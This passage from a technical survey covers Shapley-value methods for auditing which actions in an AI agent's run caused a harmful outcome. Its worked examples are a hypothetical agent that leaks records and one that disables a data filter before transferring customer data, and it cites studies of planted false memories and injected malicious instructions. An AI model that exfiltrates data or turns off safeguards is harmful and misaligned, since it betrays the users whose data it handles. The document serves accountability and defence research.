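The measurement taken after one action is also the measurement before the next, so one order of $n$ actions takes $n+1$ evaluations and gives every action a credit. Mitchell, Cooper and colleagues (2021) point out in *Sampling Permutations for Shapley Value Estimation* that this is about half as many evaluations as measuring each change separately.

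The shuffled order determines only which actions are in the coalition. The replay still executes them in their original order, so the agent never copies files before creating them. A commenter on the blog post *Shapley Value Attribution in Chain of Thought* doubted that every order should count when sequence matters. Excluding orders that are chronologically impossible does change the attribution.

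Suppose that in the storage run, harmless defaults replace the dropped actions, and the records leak only if the coalition contains action 310 (the public folder), action 1,212 (the plan) and action 1,940 (the copy). The outcome stays at 0 until the last of these three joins, and that action gets a credit of 1. Each of the three comes last in a third of all orders, so each has a Shapley value of 1/3. The other 1,997 actions get a credit of 0 in every order.

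The idea goes back at least to 1960, when Mann and Shapley used random sampling to analyse voting power in the US electoral college. The usual reference is *Polynomial calculation of the Shapley value based on sampling* (2009), in which Castro, Gómez and Tejada developed the idea into a general method and worked out its statistical properties.

### Why one continuation per coalition is enough

In a random order, an action is equally likely to land in any of the $n$ positions, and once its position is fixed, every set of other actions of the right size is equally likely to come before it. The Shapley formula weights these sets by the same probabilities, so the expected credit from a single random order is the Shapley value. The estimate is therefore *unbiased*, meaning that its expected error is zero, although any one estimate can still be far off.

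Random continuations do not bias the estimate. The 0 or 1 score of a single continuation is a very rough measurement of $v(S)$, but its expected value is $v(S)$, so the expected difference between two such scores is the difference between the corresponding values of $v$.

One continuation is also the best use of a fixed budget. With $m$ orders and $K$ continuations per coalition, the variance of an action's estimate is

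$$\frac{1}{m}\left(\sigma^2_{\text{order}} + \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{K}\right) = \frac{K\,\sigma^2_{\text{order}} + \sigma^2_{\text{noise}}}{mK}$$

where $\sigma^2_{\text{order}}$ comes from the choice of order and $\sigma^2_{\text{noise}}$ from the randomness of the continuations. The cost is proportional to $mK$. If that is fixed, the variance is smallest at $K=1$, so a second continuation is better spent on a new order.

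*IMPACT-VLA* (Kim and Park, 2026) uses permutation sampling for robots controlled by a vision-and-language model. It divides each task into 12 to 24 blocks, such as the wrist camera's images during the first phase of a movement, and draws 128 orders with one simulated attempt per coalition. Every attempt within an order uses the same random seed, which reduces noise in the differences between attempts without adding bias. In artificial games with known Shapley values, 128 orders gave a mean absolute error below 0.03 and a rank correlation above 0.89.

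### How many orders an auditor needs

Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an average of independent, bounded measurements is likely to stray from its expected value. Maleki and colleagues (2013), in *Bounding the Estimation Error of Sampling-based Shapley Value Approximation*, applied it to Shapley values. If the outcome is between 0 and 1, each credit is between −1 and 1, and for one action the inequality gives

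$$P\bigl(|\hat\phi_i - \phi_i| \ge \varepsilon\bigr) \le 2\exp\left(-\frac{m\varepsilon^2}{2}\right)$$

where $\hat\phi_i$ is the estimate from $m$ orders. An auditor needs all $n$ estimates to be accurate at once. The chance that at least one misses is no greater than the sum of the separate chances, $2n\exp(-m\varepsilon^2/2)$. Setting this equal to an acceptable failure probability $\delta$ and solving for $m$ gives

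$$m = \frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2n}{\delta}$$

*MeClear* (Yang, Sun et al., 2026) derives the same formula for the memories that an agent retrieves before answering. It notes that credits from the same order need not be independent, because the last step only adds up probabilities.

With $\delta = 0.05$, the formula requires:

| Actions | Largest error allowed | Orders | Evaluations |
|---|---|---|---|
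| 20 | 0.05 | 5,348 | 112,000 |
| 200 | 0.05 | 7,190 | 1.4 million |
| 2,000 | 0.1 | 2,258 | 4.5 million |
| 2,000 | 0.05 | 9,032 | 18 million |
| 2,000 | 0.01 | 225,796 | 452 million |

The number of orders needed grows slowly with the length of the run, but each order takes more evaluations when the run is longer. If each of the 18 million evaluations took three days, like the original storage job, running them one after another would take about 150,000 years. Replaying the run 16 times from every action takes 32 million actions, which would be enough to evaluate eight orders.

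Most of this effort goes into measuring values near zero. If no action has a negative Shapley value and the values sum to at most 1, no more than 20 of the 2,000 actions can reach 0.05, and the other 1,980 or more have values smaller than the permitted error.

An action with a small Shapley value can still be necessary for a harmful outcome. If a leak needs 40 actions jointly, each has a Shapley value of 0.025, even though removing any one of them would prevent the leak. An estimate with an error of up to 0.05 cannot distinguish these actions from irrelevant ones such as file listings. To find them, an auditor needs a smaller error, and halving the error requires sampling four times as many orders.

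The formula is also conservative because it has to hold for any value function. Yang and colleagues describe the number it gives as sufficient in the worst case but not necessary. For 24 blocks and 128 orders, it guarantees only that every error is below 0.33. Kim and Park's average error was a tenth of that, though their largest error must have been higher than the average.

In the noise-free version of the storage run, sampling eight orders would give each of the three causes at least one credit with 88% probability, and sampling 15 would do so with 99% probability. No other action would get any credit, so the auditor could identify the causes long before the estimates settled near 1/3.

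This no longer works when outcomes are noisy. Suppose a coalition without all three causes still produces a leak 1% of the time, because the agent sometimes exposes the records in another way. An average order doesn't include all three causes until about three quarters of the way through, so about 15 chance leaks happen before then, and each usually gives a credit of 1 to a harmless action. After eight orders, more than 100 harmless actions would have received credit at least once. The auditor needs more orders mainly to average out these false credits.

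### Reversed orders

*Antithetic sampling*, which pairs each order with its reverse, is the most common way to get more accurate estimates from the same number of evaluations. An action that joins early in one order joins late in the other. In the password example, a single pair gives each action its exact Shapley value of ½.

In the storage run, the last of the three causes to join gets the credit. Reversing the order gives the credit to the cause that originally joined first. No action gets credit in both orders, so the variance is half that of two independent orders. *Efficient Shapley Performance Attribution for Least-Squares Regression* (2023) reports a similar gain in regression models. Reversed pairs often converged more than twice as fast, but helped little when the input data were badly conditioned, as happens when some inputs nearly duplicate others.

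Pairing each order with its reverse can also waste half the budget. If harm occurs as soon as any two of three actions are present, the second action to join gets the credit. That action is also second in the reversed order, so evaluating the reverse adds no information.

Shah uses reversed pairs in Causal Agent Replay, but they are of limited help when the agent behaves randomly, because reversal reduces only $\sigma^2_{\text{order}}$. A harmless action's credits vary only because the continuations are noisy, and reversing the order does not make independent continuations less noisy. The same limit applies to the more elaborate schemes that Mitchell and colleagues tested, which spread the sampled orders evenly over all possible ones. These schemes gave smaller errors than random orders with the same number of evaluations, but the tests used value functions that always return the same output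 for the same input, namely prediction models.

### Sampling by position

An action's contribution often depends on how many others are already present, so another approach, *stratified sampling*, samples each position separately. Castro, Gómez and colleagues (2017), in *Improving polynomial estimation of the Shapley value by stratified random sampling*, treat each combination of player and position as a separate group (stratum) and take more samples from groups where contributions vary more. They report gains of about 30% on average and more than 80% in the best case.

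A run of 2,000 actions has 4 million such strata. Sampling each one once takes two evaluations, or 8 million in total. The auditor also needs to know where contributions vary most, and *Relation-Stratified Sampling for Shapley Values Estimation in Relational Databases* (2025) explains that adaptive schemes have to estimate unknown variances during sampling. That takes at least two samples per stratum, which raises the total to 16 million evaluations, almost as many as the worst-case formula requires for plain sampling. Coarser strata, such as ten ranges of positions, would avoid this problem but remove less of the variance.

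### Sampling only the correction

If the auditor has a cheap model that roughly predicts each contribution, replays can be used just to measure its errors. *Scaling Shapley Energy Attribution to Large LLM Batches* (2026) applies this to dividing the electricity used by a server among the requests it processes together. A simple formula gives each request's Shapley value under a simplified model of the server. For each sampled order, the method computes a request's contribution twice, once by replay and once with the simplified model, and adds the average difference to the formula's answer:

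$$\hat\phi_i = \phi_i^{\text{model}} + \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\bigl(\Delta_{ij}^{\text{replay}} - \Delta_{ij}^{\text{model}}\bigr)$$

Here $\Delta_{ij}$ is the contribution of request $i$ in order $j$. The estimate is unbiased even if the model is wrong, because the model's expected contribution cancels out. It needs far fewer orders when the model's contribution is close to $\Delta_{ij}$. No such formula exists for a general agent run, so an auditor would first have to build a model that takes little compute, and a poor model could add variance.

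### Stopping an order early

*Truncated* sampling stops adding actions to a coalition once its outcome is close to that of the full run, and gives the remaining actions zero credit on the assumption that they would add little. *A Survey on Data Markets* (2024) lists Ghorbani and Zou's work on valuing training data as a source of this method. The method suits that problem because additional data usually improves a model less and less.

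But an agent's actions can undo each other. Suppose an agent turns on a filter that blocks outgoing data, turns it off again, and then transfers customer records to an outside address. The records leak if the coalition contains the transfer, unless it also contains turning the filter on but not turning it off. The exact Shapley values are 5/6 for the transfer, 1/3 for turning the filter off and −1/6 for turning it on.

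With truncation, evaluation of any order that begins with the transfer stops after that first action, because the records have already leaked. Turning the filter off therefore gets a share of only 1/6, half its exact value, and turning it on gets 0. The shares still sum to 1, so checking the total does not reveal the error. An audit must not undercount an action that disabled a safeguard. Shah avoids truncation for a similar reason, noting that it can skip a pivotal late step.

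Truncation is even worse when each coalition gets only one noisy continuation. If incomplete coalitions leak 1% of the time, an order reaches its first chance leak after about 100 evaluations on average. The auditor would stop there and credit the action that had just joined, almost always before all three real causes were in the coalition. Averaging several continuations before deciding whether to stop would prevent most of these mistakes. But in the storage run, stopping early saves only about a quarter of the evaluations, and the extra continuations would add far more than that.

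### Reusing stored coalition values

Different orders can produce the same coalition, so storing each coalition's result avoids measuring it again. *Practical do-Shapley Explanations with Estimand-Agnostic Causal Inference* (2025) recommends this because such repeats are common. With 10 actions there are only 1,024 coalitions, but 1,000 orders require 11,000 evaluations if results aren't stored.

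If the outcomes are random, reusing stored ones can make an estimate look much more certain than it is. For example, two actions might have no effect on an outcome that is harmful half the time. The auditor runs one continuation for each of the four coalitions and by chance gets 0 for the empty coalition and 1 for the other three, the same values as in the password example. Each action then gets a credit of 1 when it joins first and 0 when it joins second. After 1,000 orders, the usual 95% confidence interval for each action's Shapley value is about 0.47 to 0.53, although the true value is 0. The interval is too narrow because the formula treats the 1,000 credits as independent evidence, but they all come from the same four continuations.

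Shah therefore measures each coalition afresh in every order. Yang and colleagues do store values, and they state that their error formula covers only the gap between the sampled estimate and the exact answer for the stored values, not errors in those values themselves. An auditor who stores values can still get an interval that reflects both kinds of error by repeating the whole procedure several times with new continuations and comparing the results.

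Storing coalition values for reuse saves little when a run has many actions. With 2,000 actions, almost all repeats are coalitions that keep or drop at most one action, so reuse over 9,032 orders would save about 0.2% of the evaluations.

Stored values are more useful when there are few players. In *SkillShapley*, Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) study written instructions for agents, with 9 to 11 steps each. They choose each new coalition so that it differs by one step from several already measured. In a trial with 10 steps, the first phase of their method got 206 one-step comparisons from 99 coalitions, while ordinary permutation sampling got 115 distinct ones. They describe the estimate as biased because the method deliberately measures uncertain regions more often. They allow up to $3n^2$ coalitions, which is 300 for 10 steps but 12 million for 2,000.

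### AgentSHAP and other small-scale uses

*AgentSHAP* (Horovicz, 2025) estimates how much each available tool contributes to an agent's answer. The players are the tools, and a coalition is the set of tools the agent may use for one prompt. The value function is the similarity in meaning between the agent's answer with those tools and its answer with all of them, measured by comparing embeddings of the two answers.

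AgentSHAP samples random subsets of tools instead of random orders, so the argument that random orders give an unbiased estimate does not automatically apply. It first removes each tool in turn, then tests a fixed fraction of the remaining subsets. With eight tools and a fraction of one half, this takes about 130 runs of the agent, compared with 256 to test every subset. The number of runs still roughly doubles with each additional tool, so 20 tools would take about 524,000 runs.

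Horovicz tested it with GPT-4o-mini on questions about arithmetic, share prices and general knowledge:

- With three tools and nine prompts, the scores from three repetitions had an average cosine similarity of 0.945 (1 means identical proportions), and the expected tool always came first.
- Removing the highest-scoring tool reduced the answer's similarity to the original by 0.67 on average, compared with 0.05 for the lowest-scoring tool.
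- After Horovicz added four irrelevant tools to the three, the expected tool scored 0.53 on average and the irrelevant ones 0.07. The expected tool came first for six of seven prompts.

These cases are easy because each question has one obvious tool. Three tools have only eight subsets, and AgentSHAP tests most of them, so the first result reflects how consistently the agent answers more than how well the sampling works. The value function would also measure harm poorly. If an agent used a tool to leak records but wrote the same reply it would have written without that tool, the tool would score close to zero.

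Yang and colleagues provide stronger evidence that a few orders can find causes that single removals miss. They planted false memories in 745 cases where the agent retrieved five memories at a time. When two false memories each sufficed to cause a wrong answer, removing one memory at a time identified 12.3% of these false memories, while 16 random orders identified 83.2%. Across all cases, recall rose from 67.6% with four orders to 85.9% with 16. The method still failed to select every planted memory in 13.3% of cases, even though five memories have only 32 coalitions, few enough to test them all.

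Sampling is also manageable when the players are whole agents. According to *Who Gets the Reward & Who Gets the Blame?* (2025), a few hundred sampled orders are enough to give a stable ranking of the agents in a team. The ranking shows which agent to examine, but not which of its actions mattered.

### Runs with hundreds of actions

The runs in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tang, Mei and colleagues, 2026) come closest to the length of a real audit. Tang and colleagues simulate economies, stock markets and social networks in which 10 or 20 language-model agents act at every time step until inflation, prices or opinions become extreme. The runs average 338 actions for economies, 272 for stock markets and 412 for social networks. For each run, they draw 1,000 random orders of the actions, which takes roughly 270,000 to 410,000 evaluations.

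This is practical because no language model chooses actions during an evaluation. Only the simulator runs again, repeating the kept actions as recorded and replacing each dropped one with a fixed safe action, such as leaving a portfolio unchanged. Reusing recorded actions makes the counterfactuals less realistic, since a trader who panicked during the original crash still sells in a replay where the crash never began. The problem would be worse for the storage agent, whose later commands depend even more on what came before.

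Tang and colleagues checked their sampling against exact Shapley values in smaller simulations of 20 actions. With 1,000 orders, the average cosine similarity was at least 0.99 for every model they tested. With 10 orders, it ranged from 0.66 to 0.98. A few large values can dominate cosine similarity, so it could stay high even if the estimates for several minor causes were badly wrong. Accuracy on 20 actions also does not establish accuracy on 400, where the same total may be split into much smaller shares.

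They also replaced the highest-scoring actions in the full runs with safe ones and measured the change in risk. In the stock market with GPT-4o mini, replacing the top ten reduced risk by 60%, compared with 1.4% for ten random actions. In the economy with Qwen-Plus, however, replacing the top three increased risk by 32%. A Shapley value averages an action's effect over coalitions of every size, so it does not predict the effect of removing a few actions and leaving hundreds of others in place.

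## KernelSHAP and related regression methods

Regression methods use every evaluation to adjust the estimates for all the actions, whereas permutation sampling uses each evaluation for at most two actions, the one that just joined the coalition and the one that joins next.

### Shapley values as the best additive fit

Give each action $i$ a number $x_i$, and predict a coalition's outcome by adding up the numbers of the actions in it. In 1988, Charnes and colleagues showed that Shapley values are the numbers that make these predictions as accurate as possible, provided each coalition's squared error gets the right weight. For a run of $n$ actions, they minimise

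$$\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\Bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)-\sum_{i\in S}x_i\Bigr)^2, \qquad w(s)=\frac{1}{\binom{n}{s}\,s\,(n-s)}$$

under the constraint that all the $x_i$ add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$. The constraint takes care of the empty and full coalitions, which the sum leaves out.

In the filter example, call turning the filter on F, turning it off O and the transfer of customer records T. With three actions, $w(1)=w(2)=1/6$, so all six coalitions in the sum count equally. Using the constraint $x_T+x_F+x_O=1$ to simplify, the sum of squared errors becomes

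$$2(1-x_T)^2+2x_F^2+x_O^2+(1-x_O)^2$$

Its minimum is at $x_T=5/6$, $x_F=-1/6$ and $x_O=1/3$, which are the exact Shapley values. The predictions are still poor:

| Coalition | Outcome | Prediction |
|---|---|---|
| T | 1 | 5/6 |
| F | 0 | −1/6 |
| O | 0 | 1/3 |
| T, F | 0 | 2/3 |
| T, O | 1 | 7/6 |
| F, O | 0 | 1/6 |

The largest error is for the transfer with the filter left on, because an additive model cannot represent that the filter matters only if there is a transfer to block. An auditor who keeps the individual outcomes can look for large errors like this one, which point to interactions that the Shapley values do not show.

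Musco and Witter prove the equivalence by solving the minimisation explicitly. Written out, the solution is

$$\phi_i=\frac{v(N)-v(\varnothing)}{n}+\sum_{0<|S|<n} w(|S|)\,\bigl(n\,\mathbb{1}[i\in S]-|S|\bigr)\,\bigl(v(S)-v(\varnothing)\bigr)$$

where $\mathbb{1}[i\in S]$ is 1 if the coalition contains action $i$ and 0 otherwise. Every coalition's outcome appears in every action's value. In the example, the leak under {T, O} adds 1/6 to both T and O and subtracts 1/3 from F, which was absent.

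### KernelSHAP

The full sum has $2^n-2$ terms. KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced in 2017 to explain model predictions, fits the additive model to a sample of them:

1. Measure the outcome with no actions kept and with all of them kept.
2. Draw a coalition size $s$ with probability proportional to $1/(s(n-s))$, then a random coalition of that size.
3. Evaluate that coalition, and repeat until the budget runs out.
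4. Solve the least-squares problem for the sampled coalitions, under the same constraint on the total.

Step 2 samples each coalition with probability proportional to its weight $w$, so the sampled coalitions count equally in step 4. This sampling strongly favours very small and very large coalitions. With 2,000 actions, about 36% of the draws keep at most ten actions or drop at most ten.

The usual implementations add two refinements. First, they avoid repeats by evaluating every coalition of a given size exactly once if the budget covers them all. Musco and Witter found that this makes little difference when there are many players. Second, they evaluate each sampled coalition together with its complement, the coalition of all the actions it leaves out. In Musco and Witter's experiments, this pairing cut the squared error of their own method by a factor of about four or more.

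In the explicit solution, the outcomes of a coalition and its complement have equal and opposite weights in each action's value, so only the difference between them matters. This helps explain why pairs work so well. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* (2026) describes this as splitting the value function into an odd part, which changes sign when a coalition is swapped for its complement, and an even part, which stays the same. Shapley values depend only on the odd part, and pairs remove the even part. In the alarm example, every coalition has the same outcome as its complement, so the value function is entirely even and both Shapley values are zero.

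Pairs do not help with every value function. Li, Yu and Low (2026) worked out in *Adalina* when pairs reduce the expected total squared error of an unbiased variant of KernelSHAP. Pairs always reduce it if the outcome never changes sign, as when harm is scored 1 and its absence 0.

### Leverage SHAP and its theorem

Lundberg and Lee's sampling probabilities are a heuristic. Musco and Witter's method, Leverage SHAP, replaces them with *leverage scores*, a standard measure of how much a regression depends on each data point. A coalition's leverage score turns out to be its weight multiplied by $s(n-s)$:

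$$\ell_S = w(s)\,s\,(n-s)=\binom{n}{s}^{-1}$$

The leverage scores of all coalitions of a given size therefore sum to 1, so Leverage SHAP draws the size uniformly from 1 to $n-1$. In a run of 2,000 actions, only 1% of draws keep at most ten actions or drop at most ten. Leverage SHAP also samples each coalition together with its complement, avoids repeats, and reweights the sampled coalitions to correct for the changed probabilities.

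The theorem says that a number of evaluations on the order of

$$n\log\frac{n}{\delta}+\frac{n}{\varepsilon\delta}$$

is enough to ensure, with probability at least $1-\delta$, that the weighted squared error of the estimated model's predictions is at most $1+\varepsilon$ times the minimum. The $n\log n$ term makes the sampled regression behave like the full one. The other term sets the accuracy.

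This guarantee concerns predictions of coalition outcomes, while an auditor wants accurate shares. Musco and Witter derive a bound on the shares from it. If $M$ is the minimum weighted squared error, their argument gives

$$\sum_i(\tilde\phi_i-\phi_i)^2\le \varepsilon\, n\, M$$

where $\tilde\phi_i$ is the estimate. They state the bound as $\varepsilon\gamma\sum_i\phi_i^2$, where $\gamma$ measures how badly even the best additive model fits. On four small datasets, $\gamma$ was below 1 in at least three quarters of cases. The value is higher for the storage run, in which the leak needs three actions jointly: $nM$ is 5/6 and $\gamma$ is about 2.5. If the leak needed 40 actions jointly, $\gamma$ would be above 130. The guarantee is therefore weakest when harm requires many steps together.

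The theorem bounds only the total squared error, so all of the permitted error may fall on a single action. In the storage run with $\varepsilon=0.1$, the total can be as high as 0.083. An estimate could then put action 310 below 0.05, when its exact share is 1/3, and still satisfy the theorem, so an auditor relying on it could miss an important cause.

Estimating every Shapley value to within a constant factor is intractable in general. Musco and Witter compare a value function that is zero for every coalition with one that is zero for all but a single coalition. Every Shapley value is zero in the first case, while the actions in the exceptional coalition have tiny nonzero values in the second. To be right within any constant factor, a method has to determine whether such a coalition exists, which may take all $2^n$ evaluations if it can only evaluate the value function. The problem is NP-hard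 even when the method can read the value function as a logic circuit, because it then amounts to deciding whether any input makes the circuit output 1. An auditor therefore cannot conclude from an estimate close to zero that an action's share is exactly zero.

Musco and Witter tested Leverage SHAP on prediction models whose exact Shapley values they could compute. Averaged over datasets and sample sizes, its squared error was half that of the optimised KernelSHAP in the widely used SHAP library, excluding cases where both were essentially exact. The average includes a dataset with eight inputs, where the error was more than 90% lower. On the two largest real datasets, with 79 and 101 inputs, it was 25–47% lower, which is probably a better indication of the improvement on long runs. Halving the squared error reduces a typical individual error by only 29%. The version they tested fixes how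 many coalitions of each size it draws, so the proof does not apply to it directly, though they expect the guarantee to hold.

KernelSHAP had no comparable guarantee when Musco and Witter first submitted their paper. *A Unified Framework for Provably Efficient Algorithms to Estimate Shapley Values* (Chen, Seshadri and colleagues, 2025) proves one. In the worst case, KernelSHAP's bound is larger than Leverage SHAP's by a factor of about $\log n$, but it can be smaller by a factor of up to $n/\log n$ if the additive model's errors are concentrated in very small or very large coalitions. Sampling in proportion to the geometric mean of the two methods' sampling probabilities is never worse than Leverage SHAP by more than a constant factor, and can be better by a factor of up to $\sqrt n$. An auditor cannot use these bounds to calculate a budget or choose between the methods, because the bounds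 depend on outcomes of coalitions that the auditor has not measured.

### The same error from random orders and from regression

For 2,000 actions, $n\log n$ is about 15,000 evaluations, ignoring constant factors. This is as many as seven or eight random orders require, and it means executing about 30 million actions. The accuracy term, $n/(\varepsilon\delta)$, is usually larger. With $\varepsilon=0.1$ and $\delta=0.05$ it is 400,000, so "$n\log n$" understates the number of evaluations needed for accurate shares.

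The 18 million evaluations for permutation sampling guarantee that each error is below 0.05, so that figure can't be compared directly with a bound on the total squared error. Li, Yu and Low's analysis allows both methods to be compared on total squared error. For the unbiased variant of KernelSHAP with geometric-mean sampling, they prove that the number of evaluations needed to keep this error below $\varepsilon^2$ grows as $(n/\varepsilon^2)\log(1/\delta)$. For 2,000 actions, a total squared error of 0.01 and 95% confidence, their formula gives about 28 million evaluations. The same inequality gives about 6 billion for permutation sampling, because it must cover the case where the outcome flips every time an action joins.

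Real outcomes are rarely that erratic. The next table gives the approximate number of evaluations needed to reduce the expected total squared error to 0.01 in the storage run. In the last column, coalitions without all three causes still leak 1% of the time, and each evaluation is a single continuation.

| Method | No noise | 1% chance leaks |
|---|---|---|
| Random orders | 133,000 | 6.1 million |
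| Random orders with their reverses | 67,000 | 6.0 million |
| KernelSHAP with pairs | 91,000 | 113,000 |
| Leverage SHAP without pairs | 167,000 | 182,000 |
| Leverage SHAP with pairs | 33,000 | 52,000 |

These numbers follow from each estimator's large-sample variance and are probably somewhat too low for the regressions. Without noise, regression has only a modest advantage, and KernelSHAP needs more evaluations than reversed orders do. With noise, Leverage SHAP needs less than a hundredth as many evaluations as random orders do. A random order assigns the whole effect of a chance leak to one or two actions, while a regression spreads it over all 2,000, where it largely averages out across evaluations.

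With 15,000 evaluations of the noisy storage run, Leverage SHAP would have a typical error of roughly 0.005 per action, so three causes with shares of about 1/3 each would stand out clearly. If 40 actions were jointly needed, each would have a share of only 0.025 and the typical error would rise to around 0.015, so dozens of harmless actions would score as high as the real causes.

Musco and Witter tested the effect of noise by adding random errors to every evaluation, with ten evaluations per player. Leverage SHAP did at least as well as the library's KernelSHAP on every dataset when the noise had a standard deviation of up to 0.1. At 0.5 and above, most of the error came from the noise, and the two methods had similar errors. For comparison, the outcome of a single continuation has a standard deviation of 0.1 if it leaks 1% of the time and 0.5 if it leaks half the time. This comparison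 is loose because the outcomes in their tests were predictions on various scales.

The regression forces the estimates to add up to $v(N)-v(\varnothing)$, so any error in measuring those two values passes into the total. An auditor should average many continuations of the empty coalition, which takes little compute compared with the rest of the estimation.

Solving the regression takes little computation compared with replaying an agent. It requires on the order of $mn^2$ arithmetic operations for $m$ evaluations, or about 60 billion here, which an ordinary computer can do in seconds. The unbiased variant needs only about $mn$ operations because it inserts the sampled outcomes into the explicit solution instead of fitting a regression. Chen and colleagues found that the fitted regression was generally more accurate for the same number of evaluations, including on images with 3,072 inputs.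 That accuracy justifies the extra arithmetic when each evaluation executes thousands of agent actions.

### Fewer evaluations than actions

A regression with 2,000 unknowns and one constraint needs at least 1,999 independent equations for a unique solution, and each coalition supplies at most one. With 1,000 evaluations, infinitely many sets of shares fit the data equally well. For example, if two actions always appear together in the sampled coalitions, it is impossible to tell from the data which of them mattered. Musco and Witter's definition selects the solution whose shares have the smallest sum of squares, which spreads the credit over many actions and understates the real causes.

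Sampling each coalition together with its complement raises the minimum number of evaluations further. Once the total is fixed, the two outcomes measure the same sum of shares, so each pair gives only one independent equation. A run of 2,000 actions therefore needs about 4,000 evaluations with pairs, compared with about 2,000 without.

The minimum of 2,001 evaluations is enough only when the additive model is exactly right. Mayer and Wüthrich (2025) note in *Shapley Values* that KernelSHAP is then exact once the sampled coalitions determine a unique solution. But leave-one-out effects would also be exact in that case, with the same number of evaluations and no regression.

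An auditor who wants to use fewer evaluations has to make a further assumption, most often that only a few actions matter. Regression can include this assumption by penalising nonzero shares. The SHAP library offers such a penalty, which Chen and colleagues switched off for their comparisons. The assumption is plausible for the storage run, where 1,997 of the 2,000 actions are irrelevant. But when many small steps cause the harm together, the penalty may reduce some of their shares to zero.

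### Adding interactions to the regression

Since the additive model's misfit drives the error, a natural improvement is a model that fits better. Fumagalli, Witter and Musco (2026), in *PolySHAP*, add terms for pairs, triples or larger groups of players. Each term counts only if the coalition contains the whole group. After fitting the model, they divide each group's coefficient equally among its members:

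$$\phi_i=x_i+\sum_{T\ni i}\frac{x_T}{|T|}$$

In the deletion example, the fitted model has a coefficient of 1 for the pair and 0 for each action alone, so each action gets one half.

The theorem for Leverage SHAP still holds if the number of terms replaces the number of actions. The budget also has to exceed the number of terms, or the regression is underdetermined again. A run of 2,000 actions has 1,999,000 pairs and about 1.33 billion triples, so a full model with pairs already needs more than 2 million evaluations.

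Sampling complementary coalitions gives KernelSHAP much of the benefit of pair terms without fitting them. Mayer and Wüthrich proved that KernelSHAP with complementary coalitions is exact if no interaction involves more than two players. Fumagalli and colleagues extended this result by showing that, for every value function, the estimates are identical to those from a model that also includes all pair terms, as long as there are enough evaluations to fit that larger model. They conjectured that the pattern continues, with fitting three-way terms making four-way terms redundant, and so on. *An Odd Estimator for Shapley Values* proves this conjecture.

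With complementary coalitions, PolySHAP improves on KernelSHAP only by adding triples. Fumagalli and colleagues tested it on problems with 8 to 101 players. Including all the triples gave the best results on several of the smaller problems, but with 60 or more players they could include only a small selection, and the gains were modest. Other methods replace the polynomial with decision trees or, as in *ShaplEIG* (Rundel, Fumagalli and colleagues, 2026), with a Gaussian process.

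For larger problems, Fumagalli and colleagues add $n\log\binom{n}{3}$ triples. With 2,000 actions, that is about 42,000 triples, or 0.003% of all possible triples. The storage run needs only the triple of actions 310, 1,212 and 1,940. Adding it would make the model fit the noise-free outcomes exactly, but an auditor who knew which triple to add would already have found the cause.

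## Grouping actions and using their order

A regression with one unknown per action needs at least about as many evaluations as the run has actions. An auditor can use fewer by treating each group of actions as a single player. Groups can be equal blocks of the log, subtasks such as "copy the files", or whole agents in a team. Each replay then keeps or drops whole groups, and the Shapley formula applies as before.

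Ten groups of 200 actions form only 1,024 coalitions, so an auditor can evaluate all of them. Grouping doesn't shorten each evaluation, because the agent still has to work through the rest of the job. The 1,024 evaluations execute about 2 million actions, roughly as many as replaying the storage run once from every action.

A group's value generally differs from the sum of its members' values. Suppose the auditor splits the storage log in half after action 1,000, which puts action 310 in the first half and actions 1,212 and 1,940 in the second. The records leak only if the agent keeps both halves, so each half gets a value of 1/2. But the members' ordinary Shapley values sum to 1/3 in the first half and 2/3 in the second.

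### The Owen value

The Owen value divides credit between groups first and then within each group. Guillermo Owen introduced it in 1977 for games whose players belong to groups formed in advance. Like the Shapley value, it averages an action's contribution over random orders, but only those in which the members of each group join consecutively.

Let $P_1,\dots,P_m$ be the groups, and let action $i$ belong to group $P_k$, which has $p$ members. If $Q_H$ is the set of all actions in the groups listed in $H$, the Owen value of $i$ is

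$$\psi_i=\sum_{H\subseteq\{1,\dots,m\}\setminus\{k\}}\ \sum_{T\subseteq P_k\setminus\{i\}}\frac{|H|!\,(m-|H|-1)!}{m!}\cdot\frac{|T|!\,(p-|T|-1)!}{p!}\,\bigl[v(Q_H\cup T\cup\{i\})-v(Q_H\cup T)\bigr]$$

The first fraction is the Shapley weight for the order of the groups, and the second is the weight for the order within the group. The members' Owen values sum to their group's value.

If the log is split into two groups at its midpoint, action 310 gets ½, and actions 1,212 and 1,940 get ¼ each. If the three actions were in separate groups, each would get ⅓. The 
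choice of groups therefore affects the shares, so an auditor who reports Owen values should also report the grouping.

Two levels of grouping do not make exact computation feasible in a long run. With 45 groups of about 45 actions, a single group's members would need roughly $2^{89}$ coalitions. The auditor can instead nest the groups by halving the run about 11 times, until every group is a single action. At each split, a coin toss decides which half joins first. Each action's value is an average over at most $2^{11}=2{,}048$ equally likely sets of actions that joined before it. Exact nested Owen values for the whole run take at most $4^{11}$, or 4.2 million, evaluations if outcomes are deterministic. That is still far too many, but a search can skip most of the groups because they contain no actions that matter.

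### How TracLLM searches

Wang, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *TracLLM*, built such a search to find which texts in a long prompt led a language model to its output. It works on inputs to one answer, but an auditor could run the same search over actions and outcomes. The user chooses a number $K$, which is 5 by default. The search then goes as follows:

1. Cut the context into halves, quarters and so on until there are more than $K$ groups.
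2. Score each group, for example by estimating its Shapley value from random orders. The value function is the probability that the model produces the same output when the prompt contains only the chosen groups.
3. Keep the $K$ groups with the highest scores and discard the rest.
4. Cut each remaining group in half, and repeat from step 2 until $K$ single texts are left.

Each round after the first scores at most $2K$ groups. With $e$ random orders per round and $n$ texts, the search takes on the order of $K e\log n$ queries, compared with $en$ for permutation sampling over single texts.

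Wang and colleagues prove that the search keeps every cause if $K$ is at least the number of causes and the outcome occurs either exactly when all the causes are present or exactly when at least one is. A group without a cause then never changes the outcome, so its Shapley value is zero. A group with a cause has a value above zero, because it changes the outcome when it joins last (if all the causes are necessary) or first (if any one is enough). It therefore ranks above every group without a cause. At most $K$ groups can contain causes, so the search keeps all of them, and the same argument applies at the next level.

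The storage run and the password example both meet the first condition. But the proof assumes exact Shapley values and outcomes without noise, while the method estimates its scores by sampling.

In their main tests, Wang and colleagues planted a malicious instruction five times in documents of 10,000 to 18,000 words and cut each document into 100-word passages. The next table gives the results for Llama 3.1 8B on MuSiQue, a set of questions that require several facts to answer. Precision is the share of reported passages that were malicious, and recall is the share of malicious passages that the method reported.

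| Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds per answer |
|---|---|---|---|
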